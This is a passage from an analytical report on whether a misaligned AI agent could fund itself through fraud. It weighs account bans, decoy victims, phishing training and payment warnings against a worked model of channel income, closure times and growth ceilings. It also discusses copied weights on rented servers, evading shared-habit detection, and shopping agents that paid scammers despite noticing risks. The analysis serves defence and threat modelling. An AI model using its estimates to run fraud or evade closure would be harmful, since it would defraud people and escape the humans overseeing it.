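Fraud that depends on a commercial model is also vulnerable because the company that provides the model can ban the account. The company may see far more than an email provider, including the instructions behind a message and many conversations from the same customer. Chen and colleagues point out that checking these instructions can reveal a criminal purpose before any message goes out, even when that purpose emerges only over several exchanges. Such checks can fail, as the content filters did with the simulated romance scams.

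AI companies seldom disclose how long a banned account had been active. In November 2025, Anthropic described a state-sponsored group that had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. These dates don't show how long the group had been using Claude before Anthropic noticed.

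The Hugging Face incident has a more complete timeline. The alert came after about a week, and shutting down most of the models took four more days. However, the incident involved a company's own test, not a customer. A company looking for one careful scammer among millions of customers might take longer. It would also have to keep the scammer from returning under another name or with somebody else's access, as the man in Trend Micro's case probably did.

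Account bans cannot stop a model that runs on the operator's own machines. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use it without an account, and the company that made it cannot see the conversations or withdraw the copy. The same is true of a misaligned AI that has copied its own weights to a rented server. Chen and colleagues reviewed 18 defences, and only three examined the instructions given to a model. Those three protect only services that can see the instructions.

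A company that rents chips to a misaligned AI can shut it down by closing its account. The company may not read what its customers run, but it can act on a stolen card, a false identity or a complaint from a victim.

### Response times compared

The response times below start from different points. Those for websites and browsers start at a report or detection, so they leave out the earlier hours, when most victims arrive.

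| Defence | Response time | Size of effect | Time to recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklisting computers that send spam (2008) | Typically within 1.5 hours of their orders, for those newly listed | 81% of Storm's reporting computers were on a blocklist | None needed while other infected computers remained |
| Removing phishing sites (2007) | Median of 20 hours and mean of 62 hours after a report | Ends the site, after about 30 victims on average | Almost immediate for the largest gang |
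| Browser warnings (2018–19) | 2 to 7 hours after detection | Success falls by more than half, then by over 90%, but 63% of victims come before detection | Not measured |
| Disconnecting McColo (2008) | Immediate once its internet suppliers acted, after complaints had failed | 60–70% less spam | Four months |
| Disconnecting 3FN (2009) | Immediate once offline | 30% less spam | Less than a month |
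| Botnet takedowns (2009–10) | Not measured | 12% less spam than in the previous quarter | Spammers switched to other botnets |
| Bulk-sender rules (2024) | Four months from announcement, about two decades after SPF | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users; effect on fraud unknown | Not measured |
| US call authentication (2021) | 18 months from law to deadline | No fall in automated calls by 2024, though complaints halved | Not applicable |
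| Retraining filters on AI-written mail | Not measured | Nine of ten detectors did worse before retraining | Not measured |
| Action by AI companies (2025–26) | Ten days of investigation in one case; a week to the alert and four days to shut down in another | Ends access to that company's models, with no effect on self-run models | Not disclosed |

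## How fast people grow wary, and what decoy victims add

A scam can also stop making money because people recognise it. Anyone who recognises it is no longer a viable victim, and in Herley's model, when the share of people who were viable victims fell to a tenth, the number defrauded fell by a factor of 24. Wariness could therefore end a fraud that filters and banks miss, but only if it spreads quickly and lasts. In most trials, training has had a small or short-lived effect.

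### Training people not to click

The most careful test of phishing training took place at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), followed 19,789 employees who received eight simulated phishing emails between January and October 2023. The organisation randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page. The page offered either advice or an interactive exercise, and its content was either generic or specific to that email. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

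People in the training groups were 9.5% less likely to click than those in the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. A fake password notice got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, up from 9.7% after the first month, which means many people who resisted the early emails fell for a later one.

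Few employees paid attention to the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than those who had started one and given up, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees also had to take a security course every year. Those who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue, which suggests that the course did little to protect them.

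*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier 15-month experiment at another company, found that this kind of training could even make people more likely to click. But warnings on suspicious emails worked, and so did letting employees report them. Reporting may be the more promising use of wary people, because a few of them can get a message blocked for everyone else.

### How long a fraud lesson lasts

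Lessons for consumers can have a large effect at first. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, randomly assigned about 2,000 US adults to a three-minute video about the warning signs of investment fraud, a text with the same information, or no lesson. Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in several offers, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). Half of those who had received a lesson got the other version three months later as a reminder. These are the average ratings for the fraudulent offers:

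| | No lesson | Text only | Video only | Lesson and reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right after the lesson | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | |
| Six months later | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The lesson reduced interest in fraud by about 40%, but six months later the effect had disappeared, except among people who got a reminder, for whom a 9.5% reduction remained. The lesson did not measurably reduce willingness to make legitimate investments in the long run, so it had not simply put people off investing. But the reminder helped mainly people with higher financial literacy and higher scores on cognitive tests. The ratings were also hypothetical. After six months of lessons and reminders, people still liked the fraudulent offers better than the legitimate ones.

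Warnings can make past victims more wary too, at least for a few weeks. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes an experiment in which volunteers phoned people who had fallen for telemarketing scams and warned them about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a researcher called with a mock offer of help with a government grant for a $279 fee. A warning about the same scam reduced acceptance after two weeks but not after four, while a warning about a different scam still reduced it after four weeks. The last result is encouraging because an AI could change its story faster than anyone could warn people about each version.

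Practice may teach people to spot scams better than advice does. In an experiment with more than 1,000 people, the only one of four online courses that helped them recognise impostor scams had them judge simulated scam emails, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*.

### Warnings at the moment of payment

The effect of a warning shown during payment has no time to fade, but victims often explain the warning away. Of the fraud victims interviewed for *Mental States*, 53% had seen a warning from the payment platform. Some skipped it, some asked the scammer about it, and others decided it was a general notice or a software fault. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only about 17 people. Interviews with victims also leave out people who heeded a warning and didn't pay.

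Banks' own figures lack a comparison group. Over two months, customers of the Australian bank NAB abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after seeing a scam alert, according to NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025). It is unclear how many of those payments were going to scammers, or how many customers later paid another way.

Figures from the bank Santander are more informative. It asked customers who were about to pay a seller on Facebook Marketplace whether they had seen the item in person, and blocked the payment if they said no. BioCatch's *Scam prevention* reports that the bank blocked 9,849 payments this way over about five months. Customers got 7,950 (81%) of them through by changing their answer, and 240 of those (3%) turned out to be scams. If the same rate applied to the 1,899 payments that customers gave up on, the block prevented about 57 scams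 and failed to prevent 240. It may have prevented more, since the customers who gave up could have been facing more suspicious sellers. BioCatch sells fraud detection to banks, but these figures don't make the warning look effective.

A person who steps in may be harder to ignore. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues surveyed 1,408 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau for *Exposed to Scams* (2019). Of those who had responded to the scammer, 20% said an organisation had tried to intervene, often through a bank teller or shop cashier. Among those who reported an intervention, 51% lost nothing. If an AI took payments online, its victims would rarely deal with a cashier who could step in.

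Better evidence may come from *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, a planned and registered trial that would randomly assign different interventions to about 150,000 users of a Chinese payment platform.

### Does a familiar scam stop working?

In the same survey, 9% of people who already knew about the scam lost money, compared with 34% of those who did not. At face value, familiarity cuts a scam's success rate by about three-quarters.

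The true effect is probably smaller, because some scams are both better known and easier to refuse. Only 3% of people who reported a fake tax demand had lost money, compared with 47% of those who reported an online purchase scam. Fake tax demands follow a recognisable script, whereas a fake shop can look like any other. DeLiema and colleagues surveyed only people who had reported a scam, so the percentages are a poor guide to the public as a whole.

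A newer survey found a weaker connection. For *Patterns in Fraud Awareness* (2026), Basaran Sahin, Parker and colleagues asked 1,509 US adults to list up to five tactics that fraudsters use. Half named a form of identity theft, but no more than 20% named any of the other four types, such as impostor scams or fake prizes. Among people whom fraudsters had targeted, those who named more kinds of fraud were no less likely to respond. People who named scams based on threats lost money less often, but the survey can't show whether the knowledge or the experience came first.

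Suppose that each month 2% of the people who don't know a scam learn about it, and 1% of those who do know it forget it or are replaced by newcomers. The share who know it then rises towards 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two-thirds. If 34% of the uninformed and 9% of the informed lose money, the average falls from 34% to about 17%. But getting halfway there takes about two years, and after the first month the average is still 33.5%. If a big news story taught half the public about the scam within a week, the average would drop to 21.5% in that week. Publicity would therefore threaten the income of an agent that needs only a few good weeks much more than gradual learning would.

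The monthly rates are invented, and nobody seems to have tracked the yield of a single scam for long enough to measure them. Some evidence suggests that old scams keep working. For *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* (2021), Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues showed 701 people a letter offering a $500,000 sweepstakes prize, a very old kind of scam, and 43% said they were willing to call the number on it. Far fewer would presumably pay, but the mail fraud records described earlier show the same kinds of victims paying over two decades.

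### Decoys thin out the victims

Defenders can lower victim density without waiting for people to learn, by adding decoy victims. If 100 people in a pool of 10,000 would pay, density is 1%, and adding 10,000 decoys would halve it. In practice, a decoy hurts a scammer more than an ordinary person who won't pay. The scammer loses almost nothing when ignored, as happens with most people, but a decoy uses up effort and can make the scammer lose an account.

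In a detailed simulation from November 2026, Satyam and colleagues tried to work out whether scammers or defenders would win if AI ran both sides. The earlier result about cheaper conversations came from the same simulation.

The simulated scammer can't see whether it is talking to a victim or a decoy. It knows what share of contacts are decoys, so if that share is 30%, it starts each conversation with p = 0.7, a 70% probability that the other side is a victim. Each reply then gives it a signal s, which is green (typical of a victim), yellow (ambiguous) or red (suspicious). The scammer updates the probability with Bayes' rule:

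new p = P(s | victim)·p ÷ [P(s | victim)·p + P(s | decoy)·(1 − p)]

If decoys give a red signal three times as often as victims do, one red signal lowers the probability that the other side is a real victim from 70% to 44%, and a second lowers it to 21%. At each turn, for up to 25 turns, the scammer decides whether to continue, test the other side or quit. It reveals its payment details only near the end, so a decoy has to remain convincing until then.

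The scammer earns 100 points for a payment, loses 5 for each turn spent on a decoy, and loses 20 for quitting. Both sides can also run out of resources. The scammer has the 50 mule accounts mentioned earlier, while the defenders start with 1,000 email identities and lose one each time the scammer recognizes it as fake. The mule accounts ran out first in every campaign, as expected from those numbers.

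With 30% decoys, the scammer made an average of 52.9 points from each victim and lost 32.3 on each decoy, for an overall average of 28 points per conversation. As the share of decoys rose, the average fell, and it turned negative between 55% and 60%. The scammer also became more suspicious, quitting fewer than 1% of conversations when 5% of contacts were decoys and 77.6% when 80% were. Decoys therefore learned the most account details in total when they made up about 45% of contacts. Adding more decoys beyond that still reduced the scammer's income but gave banks less information.

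Better detection did not help the scammer much. When the scammer could read the signals perfectly, the share of decoys that obtained account details fell from 22.9% to 2.4%. When the decoys instead became much better at imitating victims, that share rose to 51.8%. But the scammer's average payoff stayed between about 12 and 20 points in all these cases. If both sides improved together, the decoys gained the advantage, because even a scammer who reads signals better learns little from ones that already look like a victim's.

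### Why 55–60% is not a forecast

The break-even point depends on the payoffs, which Satyam and colleagues mostly chose rather than measured. They describe such thresholds as properties of their baseline, not predictions. In their points system, 20 turns with a decoy cancel out the points gained from one payment, but for an AI scammer, 20 turns might cost a few cents.

A rough recalculation in dollars shows how much this matters. Suppose conversation is free, but each account a decoy exposes costs $300 to replace, as in an earlier example. At the baseline rates, 53.4% of victims pay and 22.9% of decoys expose an account. If v is the size of a payment, the scammer breaks even when the share of decoys is

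0.534v ÷ (0.534v + 0.229 × $300)

| Payment per victim | Break-even share of decoys |
| --- | --- |
| $35 | 21% |
| $200 | 61% |
| $2,000 | 94% |

Decoys could therefore ruin a scam that collects small delivery fees long before they made a dent in investment fraud.

The simulation also assumes that everyone who is not a decoy might pay, and about half of them do. Real scammers talk to many people who reply but would never pay. If only one in ten of the real people were a potential victim, the break-even share of decoys for $200 payments would fall from 61% to about 13%. But a scammer who could hide its account until it was nearly certain of a victim could tolerate more decoys.

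### The scale of real decoys

The deployment that inspired the simulation is far smaller. Its AI decoys held just over 2,600 conversations with real scammers and exchanged 18,700 messages. In about 32% of the conversations that developed far enough, the scammers revealed payment details, after about ten turns on average. So the technique works on at least some current scammers, though many of them were probably people, not AI agents.

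If each of the 3 million fraud reports the FTC received in 2025 represented one conversation, decoys would need to hold 3.7–4.5 million conversations to make up 55–60% of the total. That is at least 1,400 times as many as they held in the deployment. The real gap is probably larger, since most victims never report.

Running 4 million decoy conversations would cost about $60,000 at the 1.5 cents that Squire paid per simulated conversation, and even at a hundred times that price, they would cost less than 0.1% of what Americans report losing to fraud. The difficulty is getting scammers to contact the decoys, which need phone numbers, email addresses and profiles that look worth approaching. A scammer who researches each target online, as the AI did in the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, might skip a decoy with no online history.

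An AI could also dilute the decoys by contacting more people. In the simulation, spreading the same number of decoys over eight times as many contacts raised the scammer's average payoff from 27.3 points to 51.8. The 50 accounts lasted 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077, so the total payoff rose about sevenfold. To keep up, defenders would have to add decoys as fast as scammers added conversations.

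Even a small share of decoys can limit what each account collects. At the simulation's rates, if 30% of contacts are decoys, an account receives about five payments before a decoy exposes it. If 5% are decoys, it receives about 24. This limit hardly matters to a scammer whose bank would have closed the account sooner anyway, but it matters more to an agent that has found one good account and can't easily get another.

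### When an assistant does the shopping

Victim density will also depend on AI assistants, which have begun to choose products and make payments for people. RUSI reports that John Lewis, a British department store, said AI agents accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier. An assistant that checks every offer could protect someone who is lonely, hurried or bad at spotting fraud, but it could also pay a fraudster without that person seeing the website.

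In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents behave on fraudulent websites. They rebuilt 363 sites that people had reported as scams, spanning 26 languages and including fake shops, rental listings and investment platforms, and ran the copies on their own computers so that no money could reach a fraudster. They gave each agent an ordinary request, such as booking a rental or buying a product, and counted it as deceived if it took the final step, usually a payment. Every site displayed at least one clear warning sign before that step. For comparison, the agents also carried out tasks on 53 legitimate sites.

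The six models fell for between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the scams. They resisted phishing much better than authorised payment fraud. They went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

The agents often noticed the problem and paid anyway. In 220 of the 492 cases where a site deceived them, they had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent questioned a $150 deposit that would go to a private individual and not count towards the rent, then sent it. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request, as if being told to book a flat meant accepting any terms the website set.

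When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether a site was a scam, they recognised 97% of the scam sites. This suggests that the models' failures come less from ignorance than from concentrating on the task, and that they may be easy to reduce. Adding a sentence to the request warning that "some websites may be scams" lowered the deception rate by 24 percentage points in the three models that received it, but also made them 3 points less likely to finish legitimate tasks.

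People forget their training, but a company could add such a sentence to every request its assistant handles, which could quickly lower victim density. However, users of the same assistant also share its weaknesses. A fraudster who finds a website that fools a popular assistant may be able to use it on many of its users, and an AI could test thousands of variations to find one.

These rates do not show whether people would be safer with an assistant, because Wu and colleagues did not test people on the same sites. They also left out the most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They made sure the warning signs were visible, adding them to about half of the sites, whereas many fraudulent shops outside the test look normal until the goods fail to arrive. Fraudsters could also design sites to win an assistant's trust. *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues,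 2026) found that agents were more likely to follow a harmful instruction from a site that had already given them useful help. Preventing web pages from authorising sensitive actions stopped every attack in that paper's test.

### Who pays when the assistant is fooled

AI assistants have already sent people to fraudulent shops. After the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, fraudsters set up copies of its website, and by June ChatGPT was including some of them in its shopping answers. Customers still decided whether to buy. RUSI's December 2026 commentary covers what happens when the assistant also makes the payment.

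Its example is a small business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that changes the bank details, and the agent pays. The owner has not clicked on anything or approved the payment, but UK law may not entitle them to a refund.

One set of rules covers payments that the customer did not authorise. The bank could argue that the owner authorised this payment in advance by letting the agent pay invoices. The owner could reply that permission to pay a supplier doesn't cover paying a stranger, and the rules don't clearly settle this. The other set makes reimbursement mandatory for scams, but it defines a scam as deceiving "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only software.

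If payments by assistants fall outside both sets of rules, receiving banks will have less reason to look for mule accounts as more people let an assistant pay. Fraudsters could then keep a mule account open longer if it collects from assistants rather than from people.

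## A worked estimate of income against closure

A self-funding agent can grow only if its channels earn enough to replace themselves before defenders close them. For a single channel, this depends on r, the income it brings in each day after freezes and running costs, on T, the number of days it lasts, and on F, the cost of opening it. The channel repays its cost if

r·T > F

In an invented example, a channel costs $500 to open, earns $200 a day and lasts ten days. It brings in $2,000, enough to replace it and open three more.

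### Why growth has a ceiling

Suppose the agent spends everything it earns on new channels. If it has M channels, they earn r·M a day, which pays for r·M/F new ones, while M/T of the old ones close. The number of channels therefore grows at a daily rate of

r/F − 1/T

In the example, that is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the number of channels doubles about every 2.3 days. Qu and colleagues describe the same race between new copies and takedowns; here, each side also has a price. If channels open and close at random at these rates, an agent with one channel still has a 25% chance of eventually losing everything. With four channels, the chance is under 1%.

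At that rate, one channel would become about 65 million within two months, so something has to slow it down. A larger operation draws more complaints and gives banks more chances to connect its accounts. A simple way to include this is to let channels close sooner as their number grows:

T = T0/(1 + M/M0)

T0 is how long a channel lasts when the agent has very few of them, and M0 is the number of channels at which closure time halves. The agent now loses M(1 + M/M0)/T0 channels a day and pays F to replace each one. That leaves a daily surplus of

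r·M − F·M(1 + M/M0)/T0

The surplus falls to zero when the number of channels reaches

M0(r·T0/F − 1)

This is the ceiling, because beyond it channels close faster than their income can replace them. The surplus is also zero when there are no channels, and since the formula is quadratic in M, it peaks exactly halfway between the two. Its largest value is

(r − F/T0)²·T0·M0/(4F)

If M0 is 100 in the example, the ceiling is 300 channels and the surplus peaks at $11,250 a day with 150 channels. Those channels earn $30,000 a day, but each lasts only four days, so the agent spends $18,750 a day replacing them.

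If defenders halve the closure time T0 to five days, the ceiling drops to 100 channels and the largest surplus falls by 78%, to $2,500. The surplus falls by more than half because each channel earns less beyond its own cost and the agent can run fewer channels.

A single agent would earn the most by stopping at 150 channels, but independent copies of it might open more. Each copy would gain from opening another channel, even though the extra complaints would shorten the life of the other copies' channels. Together they could end up with 300 channels and no surplus, so they would have to cooperate to earn the maximum.

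Some evidence suggests that larger frauds attract more attention. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has found scammers moving to smaller and faster campaigns. Its head of cybercrime research described large Ponzi-like schemes as having "lots of revenue, really high probability of failure", according to CyberScoop's *Online scam cycles are getting shorter and more effective, Chainalysis finds* (2024). But the gang behind half of all reported phishing sites in 2007 replaced its machines almost as fast as it lost them. Nobody seems to have measured M0 for any fraud.

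### Replacing the invented numbers

Some of the best evidence for r comes from blockchains, which make cryptocurrency payments visible. Chainalysis compared scams that had paid Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and language models, with scams that had no visible payments of this kind. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), given to the US Senate by the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, reports that the median scam took $4,838 a day in the first group and $518 in the second.

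This does not show that AI makes a scam nine times as profitable, because groups that buy AI tools were probably larger and better organised to begin with, and the comparison group may include many that bought theirs less visibly. The scams with AI links received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the others. Dividing daily income by daily transfers gives roughly $138 per transfer for scams with AI links and $133 for the others, so the groups with AI links seem to have collected more payments rather than larger ones.

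If the authorities freeze 12% of the money and a mule takes 10% of the rest, the agent keeps about $400 of $518, or about $3,800 of $4,838. These figures are generous for one channel, because a scam may use several. A new agent might earn far less. The email account in the earlier example, which sent 133 messages a day, would bring in about $13 a day if the agent kept half.

For closure time, Chainalysis found that scams begun in 2020 were active for an average of 271 days, and those begun in 2024 for 42 days. The true fall is smaller, because the figures were published in mid-2024, before the newest scams could have lasted long. Scammers also abandon some campaigns before anyone closes them. Forty-two days is still a reasonable upper value for T0, since one scam can outlive several accounts. Phishing sites, which lasted an average of 62 hours after being reported, suggest a lower value of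 about three days.

The cost of opening a channel is harder to find, but a leak from a group of fraudulent call centres gives some idea. Qurium (2025), a digital forensics non-profit, analysed one network's payments to marketers who brought in victims of investment fraud. The network paid roughly $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit. In one spreadsheet, two victims had each deposited $250, and the marketer received $1,350 for one and $1,250 for the other, so the network had spent about $1,000 more on each victim than it had received until they paid again.

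The network spent at least 10% of what it stole on marketing, at $1,000 per victim, so the average victim can't have paid much more than $10,000. A channel that takes $518 a day for ten days needs one such victim, which would cost $1,000 in marketing. A channel that takes $4,838 a day for 42 days collects about $203,000 and needs at least twenty, which would cost $20,000. An agent that found its own victims would pay less, but it would still need somewhere to receive the money.

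| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net income per channel per day (r) | $13 | $400 | $3,800 |
| Closure time when small (T0) | 3 days | 10 days | 42 days |
| Cost of opening a channel (F) | $300 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Channels at which closure time halves (M0), a guess | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Income per dollar spent on opening a channel | $0.13 | $4.00 | $7.98 |
| Ceiling | none | 90 channels | 209 channels |
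| Largest surplus per day | none | $6,750 | $174,000 |

### What the surplus would buy

If a dollar buys only 70 cents' worth of computing, as assumed earlier, the daily cost is about $930 for one agent with its own machine, $46,500 for a thousand agents and $116,000 for the research cluster. Income in the low case covers none of these. In the middle case, the agent can pay for seven machines, but its income is only about a seventh of the cost of a thousand agents and 6% of the cost of the cluster. Income in the high case covers any of the three.

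Cheaper computing would greatly improve the middle case. Qu and colleagues mention a model whose developer puts its running cost at about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day. The middle case's surplus would pay for about 280 agents at that price, if the AI were willing to run on that model.

The next table shows how the middle surplus of $6,750 changes if one value at a time is twice as bad or twice as good for the agent.

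| Value changed | Twice as bad | Twice as good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net income per channel (r) | $750 | $36,750 |
| Closure time (T0) | $1,500 | $18,375 |
| Cost of opening a channel (F) | $1,500 | $18,375 |
| Channels at which closure time halves (M0) | $3,375 | $13,500 |

The agent's surplus depends most on income per channel. This income counts only the money the agent keeps, so if banks froze half of what it now keeps, its surplus would fall by almost 90%. Closure time and opening cost have equal effects because the surplus depends on them only through F/T0, the cost of a channel per day of its life. A stricter identity check that doubled the price of an account would therefore reduce the surplus as much as closing accounts twice as fast.

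Doubling or halving M0 changes the estimate less than doing the same to the other inputs, but M0 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If it is 3, the middle surplus is $675 a day, which doesn't pay for one machine. If it is 300, the surplus is $67,500 a day, enough for a thousand agents.

The formula also assumes that the agent can always buy another channel. At its most profitable size in the middle case, it has 45 channels that last four days each, so it needs about 11 new ones a day, each with an account that can receive money. If it could find only one new account a day, it would have about eight channels and a surplus of roughly $2,160, still enough to pay for its own machine twice over. A shortage of accounts may therefore be more likely to keep an agent small than to bankrupt it.

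### Starting up and starting again

An agent has to pay for its machine from the first day, which makes it harder to start small. In the middle case, the machine costs $930 a day and three channels bring in about $870 a day after replacements, so an agent that starts with three gradually goes broke. Four channels bring in about $1,150 a day, and an agent that starts with four, at a cost of $4,000, can reach 45 channels in about 17 days if it reinvests everything left after paying for the machine.

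This growth ends if defenders close the whole method. If that happens on day 18, an agent that has reinvested everything for 17 days has no savings. If the method lasts 42 days, the agent can save about $5,800 a day for the last 25 days, or around $145,000. That is enough to run its machine for another five months while it looks for a different fraud. If the method lasts two years, the agent can save over $4 million. At $5,800 a day, the agent needs about 20 days to save enough for one day of the research cluster.

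Real fraud methods have lasted for very different lengths of time. Fake antivirus programs, which pretended to find viruses and charged people to remove them, were a large business around 2010. *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues, 2011) analysed server data from three such businesses, which had lasted from three months to more than two years and had taken over $130 million between them.

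This fraud, which depended on card payments, declined after police in several countries raided one gang in June 2011 and Russian authorities arrested the head of a large payment processor the next day, according to eWeek's *Fake Antivirus Declines After June Raids Shut Down Credit Card Payments*. The gang had taken about $72 million from nearly a million people. The decline fits the earlier evidence that payment accounts are harder to replace than websites.

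Other methods have survived similar action. Huione Guarantee, a marketplace where scammers bought tools and laundering services, effectively shut down after the US Treasury cut it off from the American financial system and the messaging service Telegram removed some of its accounts. But most of its sellers already advertised elsewhere and carried on "largely uninterrupted", according to Burns Koven. Scammers also made about $1 billion over three years from fake text messages about unpaid road tolls, Tom's Hardware reports. A method can evidently stay profitable for years after most people have heard of it.

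### How fast real frauds have grown

The formula's early growth looks much too fast compared with the record. The number of channels initially doubles every 2.3 days in the middle case and every 4.2 days in the high case, if the agent has no other bills. Real frauds have grown more slowly:

| Measure | Growth | Doubling time at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cryptocurrency scams, 2024 to 2025 | at least 17% | about 4 years |
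| American losses to scams based in Southeast Asia, 2023 to 2024 | 66% | about 16 months |
| Cryptocurrency sent to impersonation scams, 2024 to 2025 | 1,400% | about 3 months |

The first row comes from PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* (2026), the second from SecurityWeek and the third from Burns Koven. The figures are totals for many groups, and a single new group can grow much faster than the market. One of the fake antivirus businesses must have grown within weeks, since it lasted only three months.

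The best-known individual case is Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. US prosecutors have asked a court to let them keep its bitcoin. The US Department of Justice alleges that the group's chairman and top executives built it into one of Asia's largest criminal organisations, starting in about 2015. Prosecutors also say the chairman once bragged of taking $30 million a day from scams, SecurityWeek reports. If the group had started at $1,000 a day and taken ten years to reach that level, its income would have doubled about every eight months. It may have grown much faster, and the boast may have been false.

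Human groups have to recruit, house and supervise people as they expand, whereas an AI can start another copy of itself in minutes. Part of the difference between the formula and the record could therefore reflect a real advantage for the AI. But some steps are already fast for humans. Criminals used a phishing kit called Lighthouse to set up about 200,000 fraudulent websites in 20 days, according to Burns Koven. The sites attracted over a million potential victims, only about five per site, so setting up websites quickly is evidently not enough to draw many victims to each one.

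The surplus in the high case, about $64 million a year, is more realistic than the speed. The call-centre network in the leak paid marketers at least $11 million in twelve months, and if that was a tenth of its takings, it took in about $110 million. So frauds of that size exist, though this one had call centres in four countries and more than twenty marketing firms supplying it with victims.

### Rivals with the same models

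The formula treats the agent as if it had the victims to itself, but human criminals would compete with it, and many already use similar AI models. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to a fishery open to anyone, which suggests how this competition could end. The pool of money available to phishers refills slowly, and each theft drains it further because victims become more careful. Beyond a certain point, more effort brings in less money in total. A single owner would stop well before that, but independent fraudsters keep joining as long as the work pays better than their alternatives. The average fraudster therefore ends up only covering costs, including the wages given up elsewhere.

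As an invented example, suppose that each fraudster takes $1,000 a day minus $10 for every fraudster in the market.

| | Fraudsters | Each takes per day | All take per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One owner, cost of $200 each | 40 | $600 | $24,000 |
| Open to anyone, cost of $200 each | 80 | $200 | $16,000 |
| Open to anyone, cost of $20 each | 98 | $20 | $1,960 |

When AI cuts a fraudster's daily cost from $200 to $20, the first to use it still takes in almost $200 a day and keeps about $180. Once everyone has it, more fraudsters enter until each takes in only $20 a day, and total fraud losses fall by almost 90%. A misaligned AI that arrived at this stage would find few easy victims left. Its channels would also close sooner, because it would face filters trained on years of AI-written messages.

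Fraud does not yet seem crowded enough for cheaper scams to reduce total takings. Cryptocurrency scams took more in 2025 than in 2024, though the pool of potential victims may be growing as more people own cryptocurrency. Fraud is also harder to enter than the argument assumes, because fraudsters need payment accounts, and a shortage of accounts can protect the profits of those who have them. Herley and Florêncio were writing about stolen passwords, which they estimated cost American victims about $61 million a year. Scams that persuade people to pay now take far more.

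Their argument is more convincing about how long an advantage lasts. They cite English privateers of the 1620s, who made unusually high profits raiding Spanish and French ships until others joined in, within about four years. In the Klondike gold rush, more than 100,000 people set out within six months of the news, and the gold was largely gone in two years. Criminals can copy software faster than prospectors could reach the Yukon.

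A misaligned AI would therefore earn unusual profits mainly while it was better at fraud than the models criminals can already use. Suppose its lead doubles r in the middle case, and public models take six months to catch up. The surplus would rise from $6,750 to $36,750 a day, adding about $5.4 million over the six months. That would pay for about 46 days of the research cluster.

### When every copy has the same habits

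Copies of one model tend to make similar choices, which could help defenders find them. In Squire's test, sellers invented 33 phone numbers to reassure buyers, and all 33 were in the 555 range that films use for fictional numbers. A filter could catch these with a single rule. The sellers ran on several different models, so the habit isn't specific to one of them.

The formula assumes that channels close one at a time, but defenders could close all of them together if they spotted a habit the channels share. In the middle case, an operation of the most profitable size loses about 11 channels a day. If one closure in 1,000 reveals a habit that identifies the rest, the agent would last about three months on average. If one in 100 does, it would last about nine days, which is less time than it needs to grow.

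The agent might avoid this by changing its habits or by using other companies' models for some conversations. Squire's sellers had no reason to hide, and a seller that expected a phone call would need a working number. Human criminals also share habits, because thousands of them can buy the same kit of website templates. But they don't all buy the same kit, whereas every copy of an AI has the same weights unless it retrains some of them.

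In his Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball proposes persistent identifiers that could create a legal version of this weakness. If the identifiers were tied to a model family and enough of its agents committed crimes, institutions could refuse to deal with any self-sovereign agent in that family. Ball offers this partly as a thought experiment, and the identification system it needs does not exist. Such a system would also do little about an agent that posed as a human.

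### No fear of arrest

Fear of the police costs human fraudsters money. The Chainalysis researcher told CyberScoop that scammers have no reason to keep replacing their cryptocurrency wallets unless they worry about being detected, cashing out, or being identified through the wallets and arrested. An AI can't go to prison, so it might use each channel until somebody closed it. If that doubled T0 in the middle case, its surplus would rise from $6,750 to about $18,400 a day.

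The advantage is probably smaller than this, because arrest is a weak threat to many of the people who run large frauds. Georgian authorities brought cases against around 100 people over fraudulent call centres between 2021 and 2024, but most were junior employees and the organisers largely escaped, according to JAMnews' *Fraudulent call centre industry in Georgia*. An AI also has reason to avoid being traced, since investigators who find its machines can turn it off. People who lend it their bank accounts can still go to prison, so they may want more money for the risk.

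An AI's fearlessness might be worth more in frauds that human criminals avoid. Herley and Florêncio say that danger helped the privateers' profits last by keeping competitors away. An AI could likewise find less competition where the police are effective, or among victims powerful enough to make the police act, but its channels would also close fastest there.

### One large theft

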